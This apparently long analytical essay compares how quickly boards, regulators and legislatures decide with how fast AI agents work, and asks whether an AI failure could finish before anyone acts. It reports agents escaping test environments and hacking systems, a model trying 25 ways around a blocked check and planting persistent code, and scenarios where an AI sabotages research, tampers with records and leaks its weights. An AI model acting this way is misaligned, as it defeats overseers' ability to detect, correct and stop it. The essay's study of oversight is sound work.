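Decisions are often quicker outside formal meetings. Devine and Rutter, writing for the same think tank, note that Blair created many committees but routinely bypassed them in favour of informal meetings in Downing Street. The official inquiry into British intelligence before the Iraq war, whose conclusions Hennessy discusses in *Book launch* (2004), was concerned about this informality. Company boards may also be working more informally. NACD, the American directors' association, reported in *Boards prioritize strategic execution, technology and people heading into 2026* that more than 40% of boards were increasing their engagement between meetings.

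A researcher who measured decision time from the first paper to the date in the minutes could therefore overestimate or underestimate it. The minutes may record a choice that three people made two weeks earlier, or a formal approval that is reopened the next month. Surveys of directors don't resolve this because they measure hours worked in a year, not how long each decision takes.

### Carrying the decision out

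Decisions also take time to reach the people who will act on them. In the Australian figures for 2014 and 2015, officials released 79% of cabinet minutes within 24 hours and 94% within 48. For the National Security Committee, which met most often, the figures were 26% and 56%. Ministers can telephone in urgent cases, so late minutes don't prove that action was late. But departments that waited for the written record would have waited more than two days for nearly half of that committee's decisions.

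A heavier workload may be part of the reason. Officials released 92% of the committee's minutes within 48 hours in one earlier year, when it met 20 times, and 47% in a year when it met 43 times. But the share had already fallen to 68% in a year with only 19 meetings.

The Federal Reserve is much faster at this stage. Since 1994 it has announced each change in its target as soon as it makes it. The minutes come out three weeks later, but nobody needs them to carry out the decision. An interest rate is unusually easy to change, however, because one announcement and one trading desk are enough, whereas a board withdrawing an AI system from hundreds of customers has to reach every one of them.

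### Who decides at an AI company

The same three lengths of time apply to AI developers, but the public knows more about who sits on their boards than about how quickly the boards work. Anthropic, for example, announced that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors, had chosen Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director. Anthropic also names the trust's members. Microsoft and Google's parent company, which are in the S&P 500, have to report each year how many times their boards met, but unlisted companies don't. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, after which its yearly filings will have to include the number of board meetings.

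Even with that number, it would be unclear who can stop a model on a Saturday night. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that Anthropic's plan gives independent evaluators the same access as an employee but no power to halt anything. As far as they can see, no developer has described anyone outside the company with that power. They propose that a concern should go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. They also want someone who does not report to the chief executive to have the authority to stop certain actions, such as letting agents work outside their test environment. Time limits would cap the wait for a decision, provided the board could meet in time to respect them.

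More frequent meetings would not have helped with every recent incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That two-month delay is longer than the average wait for a quarterly board meeting. Even a board that met every week could have done little in June, because nobody yet understood what there was to report.

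## How long do regulators and legislatures take?

A board decides for one company, but regulators and legislatures make rules for whole industries, which often takes years. Estimates for the same kind of rule differ by a factor of two or more, partly because researchers start measuring at different points in the process and average over different cases.

### Writing a federal rule

A US agency usually drafts a rule, publishes the proposal in the government's official journal, takes public comments and then publishes a final version. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed 16 such rules from four agencies and found that they took just over four years on average. Adding up the phases that GAO lists for each rule gives a median of about 3.4 years.

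The fastest rule, on electronic shareholder forums, took eight months, and the slowest, on drug labelling for physicians, took more than 13 years. The four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, averaged just over one year, and the four from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven years. The size or complexity of a rule did not explain most of the variation. Management priorities also mattered, because staff set rules aside when something more urgent came up.

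GAO measured the time from each agency's best estimate of when work began to the publication of the final rule. The start dates are imprecise because staff sometimes worked on an issue for years before the official beginning. About 62% of the total time passed before the agencies published a proposal, so counting from the proposal leaves out most of that time.

A larger sample gives a much shorter time. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* covers 361 rules issued between 2005 and 2014, each with an economic effect of at least $100 million. The median time from a rule's first listing in the Unified Agenda, where agencies announce planned rules, to final publication was 401 days. About 46% of the rules took less than a year, but 40 took more than five years, including six that took more than ten. The median rises to 440 days without the 22 rules that agencies published in final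 form before listing or proposing them.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, measured from the same listing and found that rules of this size took about 2.5 years, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). In *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, the group reports that rules beginning with an additional early round of consultation took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without it, although agencies may choose that step for rules that are already contentious.

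| Study | Sample | Typical time | Spread | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 rules from four agencies | Median 3.4 years, average just over 4 | 8 months to more than 13 years | Agency's estimate of when work began |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005 to 2014 | Median 401 days | 46% under one year, 11% over five | First listing in the Unified Agenda |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules | Average about 2.5 years | Almost 4 years at the Environmental Protection Agency | First listing in the Unified Agenda |

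The last two rows differ partly because one is an average and the other a median. In Cato's sample, the 40 slowest rules took at least 230 years in total, since 34 took at least five years each and six took at least ten. Spread over all 361 rules, that adds nearly eight months to the average, but the median would be the same if those 40 rules had taken two years each. The two organisations also have different aims, as Cato's paper argues that agencies face too few obstacles to making rules, while Public Citizen complains of delay.

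The median describes ordinary work, and governments can go faster on work they prioritize. Agencies finished 61 major rules under the 2010 financial and health laws by the end of 2012. They can also skip the proposal stage in an emergency, and GAO later counted 55 expedited rules in response to COVID-19.

### Review by the White House

Significant rules from most agencies also pass through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks drafts before publication. The SEC is exempt, which may help explain its speed. An executive order gives OIRA 90 days, which can be extended once by up to 30 days, according to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013).

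*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) lists the average length of reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for every year since 1991. The average was 29 days in 1991, peaked at 137 in 2013 and was 78 in 2025, when OIRA completed 449 reviews. These figures cover the time from an agency's formal submission of a draft to the end of OIRA's review, so they exclude any informal discussion before submission.

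The 2013 peak is partly an effect of how reviews are counted. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014) notes that a review enters the statistics only when it ends. A draft under review for three years doesn't affect the average until OIRA finishes with it, and then all three years count at once. Between June 2013 and March 2014, the number of reviews that had been open for more than a year fell from 38 to 21. Clearing that backlog raised the average even though the office was catching up.

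OIRA reviews a significant rule twice, once as a proposal and once in its final form. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists the steps a new US agency regulating AI would face: up to 90 days for the first review, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 days for the second review. These total at most 240 days, less than a fifth of GAO's median of 3.4 years. Most of the time therefore goes on drafting, analysis and waiting for someone to deal with the rule, which tighter limits on review would not shorten.

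### The EU's ordinary legislative procedure

The EU passes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the text. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the 415 laws completed in the 2019 to 2024 term. These laws took 20 months on average from the Commission's proposal to signing.

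That average includes urgent files, mostly about Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which took 1.7 months on average. All other files averaged 24 months. The Parliament gives no median or range, but the time also varied with the stage at which a file ended. The 355 laws agreed at first reading averaged 17 months, and the 60 that went on to a second reading averaged 39. Nearly all of those 60 were budget proposals that were still unfinished at the 2019 election.

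The procedure may have slowed slightly. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), laws agreed at first reading took 18 months in the previous term. The new figure is 17 months, but it would have been 20 without the urgent files, which were very rare in the previous term.

These averages exclude the 43 proposals that the Commission withdrew and a 2016 proposal on social security. The social security proposal was still unfinished when the term ended because the member states had twice rejected a deal that their own negotiators had reached.

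### Congress and the UK Parliament

The US Congress enacts a far smaller share of its bills. By March 2026, 14½ months into the current two-year Congress, members had introduced 14,273 measures and enacted 79, or about one in 180, according to TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet.

A bill lapses at the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, and its supporters have to start again. The time from introduction to enactment therefore can't exceed two years, even for an idea that members have been proposing for a decade. The deadline also bunches laws together near the end of a Congress. Pew Research Center found that 151 of the 344 laws passed by the Congress of 2019 to 2021 (44%) came in its last two months. Two laws passed on the same December day could have official durations of 23 months and one month because their sponsors introduced them at different times.

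Some bills also become law as part of other bills. Of the bills the House sent to the Senate in the 2021–2023 Congress, 28% became laws in their own right, 12% became part of other laws, and 56% received no action in the Senate, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024). A researcher who tracks bill numbers would count the 12% as failures, although their contents became law.

In the UK, a bill becomes law when it receives Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, counted 51 government bills in the first year of the session that opened in May 2022. Of these, 22 had received Royal Assent, one had been withdrawn and 28 were still in progress. By the summer break, according to the Society, 34 of 56 had received Royal Assent. Bills from ordinary members become law much less often. Members introduced more than 2,500 between 2010 and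 2024, and Devine and Rutter report that 110 became law, about 4%.

These counts of bills passed give little indication of how long each one takes. In Canada, which has a similar parliamentary system, the Mulroney Institute (2023) reports that the average government bill took more than 250 days from introduction to royal assent in the parliament just before the pandemic, the longest average in decades. During the pandemic, some emergency bills went through in a day.

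### The bills that never pass

An average over enacted laws measures only how long successful bills took. Estimating when a new proposal will become law requires a different number, because the proposal may still be pending in three years or may fail. Teaching notes from Portland State University call a case censored if the event has not happened when the study ends, and warn that ignoring such cases biases the estimate.

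Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, includes pending cases for as long as they have been observed. Suppose a legislature has ten bills. Two pass after 6 months, one after 12 and one after 18. Three others are still pending after 9 months, and the last three are still pending after 24. The four bills that passed took 10.5 months on average ((6 + 6 + 12 + 18) ÷ 4).

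| Months since introduction | Bills still under observation | Bills that pass | Estimated share not yet law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 64% |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 48% |

At 12 months only five bills remain under observation, because two have passed and three are not yet 12 months old. One of the five passes, so the share not yet law falls from 80% to four-fifths of that, or 64%. The share drops below half at 18 months, so the estimated median time to become law is 18 months, much longer than the 10.5 months that the successful bills took.

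This method assumes that a pending bill has the same prospects as other bills of its age. That is reasonable for a bill in committee but wrong for one that has been defeated or withdrawn, so researchers use other models that first estimate the chance that a bill ever passes, then how long passage takes for bills that do. Estimating these separately matters most in Congress. If fewer than one measure in a hundred becomes law, there is no median time from introduction to enactment for all measures, because more than half are never enacted.

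*Legislative Funneling in Hawai’i* (2026) applies survival analysis to the bills of the state's 2025 session, treating passage as a series of procedural stages, with fewer bills remaining after each one.

### How long AI law has taken

The EU AI Act is one of the successes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives its main dates, including a recent delay to the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the courts. The table counts months from the Commission's proposal.

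| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign it | 38 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for some high-risk systems | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for the remaining high-risk systems | 87 |

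The Act took 38 months by the Parliament's measure, which ends at signing, compared with an average of 24 for non-urgent laws. It took 63 months to reach the first date on which the Commission could penalise developers of general-purpose models, so the Parliament's measure covers only 60% of the wait for enforcement.

The technology changed while lawmakers were negotiating. Late in the process, they added separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that now power chatbots and agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act still assumes a system's boundaries and risks stay fairly stable after its release, an assumption that fits agents poorly. A law that takes a long time to pass can be out of date when it takes effect, and correcting it usually requires another long legislative process.

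Regulators can also take months to use new powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. At least four months will therefore have passed between the start of the powers and the first formal investigation of these incidents, and any decision would come later. Some lawyers also argue that an exemption for research puts such testing outside the Act.

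The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

A survival analysis could not yet include the SAFE AI Act, because the draft has not been introduced and so has no starting date. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would count as a censored case. Its sponsor would have to reintroduce it, which restarts the official count. The figure of one measure in 180 is too low for these proposals, since it includes thousands of bills that nobody expected to pass, but there are too few comparable AI bills to calculate a better one.

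Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if the new Congress passed it on its first day. That would give the regulator enough time to write a major rule if it took 13 months, the median Cato found, but not if it took 2.5 years, the average Public Citizen found.

### When the regulator first hears of a problem

Passing a law is a slow way to respond to a single failure. A regulator that already has powers can respond without a new law, but only after it learns that something has gone wrong. Developers often know first, so several laws set deadlines for them to tell the authorities.

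California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is killed or injured. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting.

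The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody has died and 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The EU has postponed these requirements. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets similar deadlines for them, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

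These deadlines all run from when the developer discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, so the regulator's total delay is the time the developer takes to notice plus the time allowed for reporting. In the OpenAI case, about 60 days passed between the first sight of the agents' traffic in May and the audit in July. With a 15-day deadline running from the audit, a regulator could have waited about 75 days. A 24-hour deadline would have cut that to about 61 days, and an immediate report would have cut it only to about 60.

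The gap also makes it easier to dispute when the deadline starts. A lawyer could argue that the company became aware in May, when engineers saw the traffic, or in July, when somebody understood it. A deadline that ran from the first recorded sign of trouble would be stricter, but companies would have to report many harmless anomalies, and a regulator with few staff might take longer to find the serious ones.

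A report must then reach an office that can act on it. The EU divides enforcement between national authorities and its own AI Office, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents make it harder to tell which of them is responsible, which could delay intervention. They also doubt that governments have enough technical experts to oversee agents well. Both problems would add to the time before anyone outside the company makes a decision, even if the developer meets its reporting deadline.

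## How do the ratios lead to the claim that a failure would fit inside one decision cycle?

A fast agent could do a lot in the 60 or 75 days before a regulator learns of an incident. Whether a whole failure would fit in such a period depends on four quantities.

W is the dependent work in the failure, meaning how long one person would need, working without a break, for the steps that have to come one after another. Independent steps don't count, because an operator can give them to other copies. The speed ratio r compares the AI system with that person, E is the external waiting time, and C is the decision cycle of the institution that could stop the failure. W, E and C are in days. The failure lasts W ÷ r + E days, so it fits inside the decision cycle if

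W ÷ r + E < C.

As long as E is less than C, that is the same as

r > W ÷ (C − E).

### Worked cases

Suppose a failure takes a year of dependent work at human speed plus 10 days of waiting, and only a board with quarterly meetings can stop it. The average wait for the next meeting is 45 days, so the AI must work more than 365 ÷ (45 − 10) = 10.4 times as fast as a person to finish before the board meets. It would need 40 days at 12 times human speed and 111 days at 3.6 times.

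In the purchasing agent example, the other parts of the decision cycle took 10 days. Adding them raises C to 55 days and lowers the required ratio to 8.1.

If the external waiting time is longer than the decision cycle, even an infinitely fast agent would still be waiting when the decision took effect. The required speed ratio climbs steeply as the wait approaches the length of the cycle. For a 45-day cycle, the ratio is 24 with a 30-day wait, 73 with a 40-day wait and 365 with a 44-day wait.

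Very high ratios therefore make less difference than one might expect. Some versions of the argument use a figure of about 10 million, based on the comparison of chips with nerve cells that Erdil rejects in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Even if that figure were right, it would shorten the failure in this example only from 13 days, at 120 times human speed, to 10 days and three seconds.

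The table keeps the year of work and the 10 days of waiting, and changes the institution.

| Decision cycle | Days | Speed ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| A body that acts within a week | 7 | No speed is enough |
| The company with the purchasing agent | 26 | 23 |
| Average wait for a quarterly board | 45 | 10.4 |
| Median major US rule (Cato Institute) | 401 | 0.9 |
| Average non-urgent EU law | 730 | 0.5 |

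The ratio is below 1 in the last two rows, so one person working without rest could finish before the institution acted. Legislators and rule-makers are too slow to respond to a year-long failure whether or not an AI causes it, so AI speed matters most for institutions that decide in weeks or months.

The result also depends on when the problem arises. If the quarterly board needs 10 days beyond the wait for its next meeting, its decision takes effect between 10 and 101 days after the problem starts. A failure lasting 40 days then has about a 67% chance of ending before the decision takes effect (1 − 30 ÷ 91). At 120 times human speed the chance is about 97%. At 3.6 times it is zero, because the failure would last 111 days, longer than the longest possible cycle. Even when all four quantities are known, the inequality therefore supports only a probability that the failure fits inside one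 cycle.

### How much work fits between two decisions

Reversing the calculation shows how much dependent work an agent could do in a given time. The table uses GPT-5's task-based ratio of 3.6, for tasks that need relatively little text, and the word-based ratios of 12 at 100 tokens per second and about 120 at 1,000 tokens per second.

| Speed ratio | Work in a week | Work in a quarter (91 days) | Work in four years |
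|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 25 days | 0.9 years | 14 years |
| 12 | 84 days | 3 years | 48 years |
| 120 | 2.3 years | 30 years | 480 years |

The years in the table are years of work without sleep, so the three years in the middle equal almost 13 years of 40-hour weeks. The one-week cycle fits a cabinet, and the one-quarter cycle fits a board. Four years is the length of a US presidential term and about the average time GAO found that a federal rule takes.

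The table assumes that the agent spends all its time on productive work, never waits, and can do the work at all. A year of dependent steps is much longer than any task on which anyone has measured a ratio, and an agent that builds on an early error for months has not done a year's work.

### Which quantity is least certain

Nobody has written down the steps of a catastrophic failure and timed people doing them, so W has no measured value. The nearest published substitute is an estimate of how long AI research would take without AI. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the path from an AI that can do all the coding in AI research to superintelligence into three gaps. For each gap, they estimate how long human researchers alone would need without more training compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

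Their median estimates for the three gaps are 4, 19 and 95 years. The 80% interval is 1.5 to 10 years for the smallest gap, leaving aside a 15% chance that this gap doesn't exist, and 2.4 to 1,000,000 years for the largest. They expect AI to speed up research 5-fold at the start and 2,000-fold at the end, which would close all three gaps in about a year.

With these borrowed ranges, we can compare uncertainty about W with uncertainty about the other quantities. They are a rough substitute because they describe a whole research staff's work toward a better AI, and producing one is not necessarily a failure. A reasonable range for r is 3.6 to 120, a 33-fold difference. For C, the quarterly board with its extra 10 days takes between 19 and 92 days in 80% of cases, a 4.8-fold difference.

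For the middle gap, W runs from 2.3 to 380 years, a 165-fold difference. Multiplying the three ranges gives 165 × 33 × 4.8, or about 26,000. That exaggerates the uncertainty, because the three quantities are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If they are independent, we can express each range in factors of ten (2.2, 1.5 and 0.7) and take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 2.8 factors of ten, or 600-fold. The table repeats this for each gap and shows how much the combined range would shrink if the exact value of W or r were known.

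| Gap used for W | Human time (80% interval) | Combined range | Range if W were known | Range if r were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best coder to best researcher | 1.5 to 10 years | 73-fold | 47-fold | 12-fold |
| Best researcher to one far beyond any human | 2.3 to 380 years | 600-fold | 47-fold | 210-fold |
| That researcher to superintelligence in every field | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 730,000-fold | 47-fold | 460,000-fold |

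The speed ratio is the larger source of uncertainty when people understand the work fairly well. But most of the large-scale failures that people fear involve work nobody has done before. For those, uncertainty about W matters far more, and better measurements of tokens per second would barely help. W is small and easy to estimate for a failure like emptying a bank account, but a human thief could also do that between two board meetings.

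The external waiting time is not in the table because it is subtracted from C and doesn't multiply the other quantities. It makes little difference when it is much shorter than the decision cycle, but when it is longer, the failure can't fit inside one cycle.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's results show how much the uncertainty about human time matters. If the first milestone arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but the 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025, they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

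### From speed to loss of control

The best-known published version of the argument is AI 2027. By September 2027 in the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model, Agent-4, at about 50 times human thinking speed, so that among the copies "a year passes every week". At that speed, a week equals 350 days of human thinking without sleep. Despite the number of copies, research also speeds up only about 50-fold, because the company lacks the computing power for more experiments. The company's staff can barely follow the work, and the scenario compares them to a board of directors.

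Checking falls behind before then. People need several days to double-check one day's work by the previous model. If "several" means three, reviewers will have checked only 10 days of work after a month, and would need another 60 days to check the rest even if the model stopped.

In AI 2027, however, institutions do get to decide. In September, tests suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that might expose it, and researchers circulate a memo, which a whistleblower leaks in October. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee with the company, and the researchers ask the committee to stop all use of the model. At 50 times human speed, each copy could do about four years of work in the month this takes (30 × 50 = 1,500 days). But the committee finds the decision difficult because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The scenario therefore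 supports the view that people could not check the AI's work in time more than the view that they could not meet in time.

The quickest serious loss in the story does not depend on fast thinking. Chinese spies steal the weights of an earlier model by copying about 4% from each of roughly 25 servers, and the active part takes less than two hours. An AI monitor notices the transfer and the company tells the White House, but by then the weights are gone. In the story, Chinese intelligence had already spent years getting into the company, so most of the work was done before those two hours began, as with the 22-second hand-offs between criminal groups.

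*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project, centres on early preparation. The memo leaks on 10 October, and the President orders the company to shut Agent-4 down before the end of the month. This decision cycle takes three weeks at most, which is fast for any government, but the order still comes too late, because Agent-4 had drawn up contingency plans in September and had let Chinese hackers copy its weights. On 5 November it arranges for the weights to appear on public websites.

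In the scenario, AI also speeds up the government's side. Within a week, two AI models design and run hundreds of tests of each other that human researchers would need months just to devise. If "months" means three, that part of the investigation goes about 13 times faster (91 ÷ 7). An institution that uses AI this way shortens its own C, but only for the analysis, and it has to trust the models. The test results were ambiguous because Agent-4 had tampered with the records.

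Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses a much lower ratio. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expected it within a year or two. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser who faces a country of 50 million such geniuses. He writes that AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than humans, so "for every cognitive action we can take, this country can take ten". A ratio of ten is slightly too low for the quarterly board example, since the failure would take 46.5 days against the board's 45. The size of the imagined population may matter more to Amodei's argument than the speed of each member. He also gives the best counterargument, that these geniuses would have no bodies.

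Policy analysts have made a similar argument without a figure for thinking speed. CFG's *Advanced AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, warns that AI research agents could compress years of advances into months, which could outstrip human oversight. A year of progress each month is a ratio of 12, but that ratio is for research as a whole and already includes the time experiments take, so adding E would count that time twice.

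### Arguments that concern the institution more than the AI

Some writers seem to argue from speed but are really arguing that C is too long. For example, Peiris (2026) gives no speed ratio in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice*, but argues that safety rules judge each action separately, while danger can build up over a sequence of acceptable steps.

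One of Peiris's examples is an experiment at King's College London in which AI models played the leaders of nuclear-armed countries. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, and used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of them. A human referee updated the scenario after each round, so the models could not act faster than the referee, but the experiment had no way to detect where the play was heading.

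In the other example, an incident at Anthropic, a developer asked a model to move some code, and an automatic check the model needed went out of service. Over about 70 steps, the model tried 25 ways around the block, ending with an attempt to plant code in the developer's settings that would have lasted beyond the session. At the average rate Zhu and colleagues measured for coding agents, 155 actions an hour, 70 steps take about 27 minutes. The developer saw that the model was working outside its folder and questioned it. Someone who left the agent alone for an hour would probably have returned too late to intervene.

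Peiris doubts that better monitoring would solve this, because existing monitors watch for dangers listed in advance. An agent that invents a new route can reach an outcome nobody listed, and the time to notice in the inequality then has no upper limit.

Lawyers have a related complaint about courts. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write that legal questions about an agent's conduct are answered slowly, if at all, and only after the event, through processes with no connection to the systems that acted. They want the law to keep pace with agents and apply to each act as it happens. They propose a legal register that ties every agent to a responsible person or organisation. Software would check each action against machine-readable contracts and laws, and the responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority.

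Blycha and colleagues describe part of this as judgement written in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the same principle and point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a level they set in calm conditions. If the people who wrote a rule foresaw a failure, the decision cycle shrinks to the time a computer needs to apply the rule. Peiris's objection still applies to the failures they did not foresee.

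Rosenbacke and colleagues also reject the idea that speed takes control away from people. They define control as the power to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome, and they argue that organisations give it up gradually as they delegate. AI companies choose to build systems faster than anyone can check them because competition does not allow time for checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If checking takes longer than building, the company can see the problem before anything fails.

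### Doubts about the step from speed to outcome

Critics of AI 2027 mostly accept that AI systems will be fast, but question how much of that speed will turn into results. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* agrees that AI tools will speed up research, but calls the 2,500-fold speed-up it attributes to the scenario "colossal". At that rate, a year of progress would take three and a half hours. According to the article, the scenario gives too little detail about the specific activities that make up AI research for a reader to judge which of them AI would accelerate. The article also concedes that a real superintelligence would think of better methods than any human author could, which makes doubts about the speed-up hard to settle by argument.

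*AI 2027 Is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticizes the same point. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that stays slow limits how much the whole can speed up. In a later discussion, the critic conceded that this objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the scenario's milestones, which included more kinds of research work than the critic had thought. The critic planned to think further about the estimates of how long humans would need without AI, so the disagreement had moved from r to W.

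Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for some of this in their scenario. They suppose that AI makes writing code about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, because people still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. Their first milestone requires the AI to finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder, but not to think or write 30 times as fast.

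The supplements to the scenario use several other ratios. Dean suggests an average of about 20 times human thinking speed through 2027, and the better-known 50 for the end of the year. Dean's numbers of copies also depend on how the company divides its chips, which Dean labels a best guess and "not an informed forecast". If a board decides in 45 days, with 10 days of waiting, a ratio of 20 leaves room for 1.9 years of dependent work and a ratio of 50 for 4.8 years. The choice between them matters only if W lies between those values.

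The group has since become less confident about dates. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that his median had moved later by publication. The team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a revised model that moved the median for full automation of coding from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point.

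The argument about decision cycles depends on how fast events move once they begin, so later dates alone do not weaken it. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding within a year, and 60% that it would follow within three years. The model alone produced 26% and 43%. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on this speed than on dates, because so few people have studied the subject. Lifland's figures leave a 70% chance that the transition takes longer than a year, enough time for a quarterly board to meet at least four times. A harmful failure during the transition could be much shorter, but neither forecast includes an estimate of how long such a failure would last.

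### What the argument leaves out

The inequality holds whether an agent does three years of useful work between two board meetings or three years of damage. In AI 2027 the harm comes from a separate assumption, that training gives Agent-4 goals different from those its developers intended. The scenario has two endings, which start from the same point in October 2027 with the same model running at the same speed. Depending on the committee's decision, the company either races on and loses control or slows down and people stay in charge. Even in this scenario, then, the speed ratio does not determine the outcome.

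Early signs can lead an institution to start its decision cycle before the failure begins. In the first example, if a board has 20 days' warning, only 25 days of its 45-day cycle remain, and the AI must be 24 times as fast as a person, rather than 10.4 times, for the failure to fit. With 35 days' warning, the failure would not fit at any speed. Serious failures may well give some warning. In the later scenario, four hospital patients die in mid-2027 because a model removed a safety check from medication software, and Congress responds with new testing requirements months before the Agent-4 crisis.

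Warnings only help if people act on them, and a capable AI system might act on them too. Agent-4 makes its plans in that scenario because it expects the company to find evidence against it. If a failure includes preparation that nobody can see, the AI's head start should be added to C or, equivalently, subtracted from W.

A late discovery has the same effect as a head start. Suppose the board in the first example takes 60 days to notice the problem, roughly as long as OpenAI took to understand its agents' network traffic, and only then begins its average wait of 45 days. The decision cycle becomes 105 days and the required ratio falls from 10.4 to 3.8, close to the 3.6 estimated for GPT-5 in 2025. If the board takes a year to notice, the required ratio falls below 1, and the failure fits inside the cycle even at an ordinary human pace.

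## Which parts of a failure does faster thinking not shorten?

The worked cases use an assumed external waiting time of 10 days. The actual wait could be a few seconds or several years, depending on which external steps the failure involves.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, the rule behind one criticism of AI 2027, takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share s of the original time is fixed and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole process goes

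1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

times as fast. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting, so that s is 10%.

| Thinking speed | Hours thinking | Hours waiting | Total hours | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 | 9.9 |

The total never drops below 10 hours, so the job can run at most 10 times as fast. The first tenfold gain in thinking speed saves 81 hours, the second saves 8.1 hours, and the third saves about 49 minutes. By the same rule, a failure with a year of dependent work and 10 days of waiting can run at most 37.5 times as fast as it would at human speed (375 ÷ 10).

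Faster thinking doesn't shorten waiting, so waiting takes up a larger share of a faster worker's time. If a person spends 10 of 100 hours waiting, a system that thinks 10 times as fast spends 10 of 19 hours waiting, or 53%. Coding agents already spend so much of each round running tools that faster text generation alone could make them at most 1.7 times as fast.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps stay the same. An agent may be able to skip a wait, overlap it with another or find a method that doesn't require it. Much of the disagreement about AI and bottlenecks is over how often agents can do this.

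### Where the waiting comes from

Faster thinking can't shorten some experiments. Nobody can learn in a week whether a drug is safe to take for six months. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because researchers there can get far by reasoning or simulation. They expect smaller speedups in particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments.

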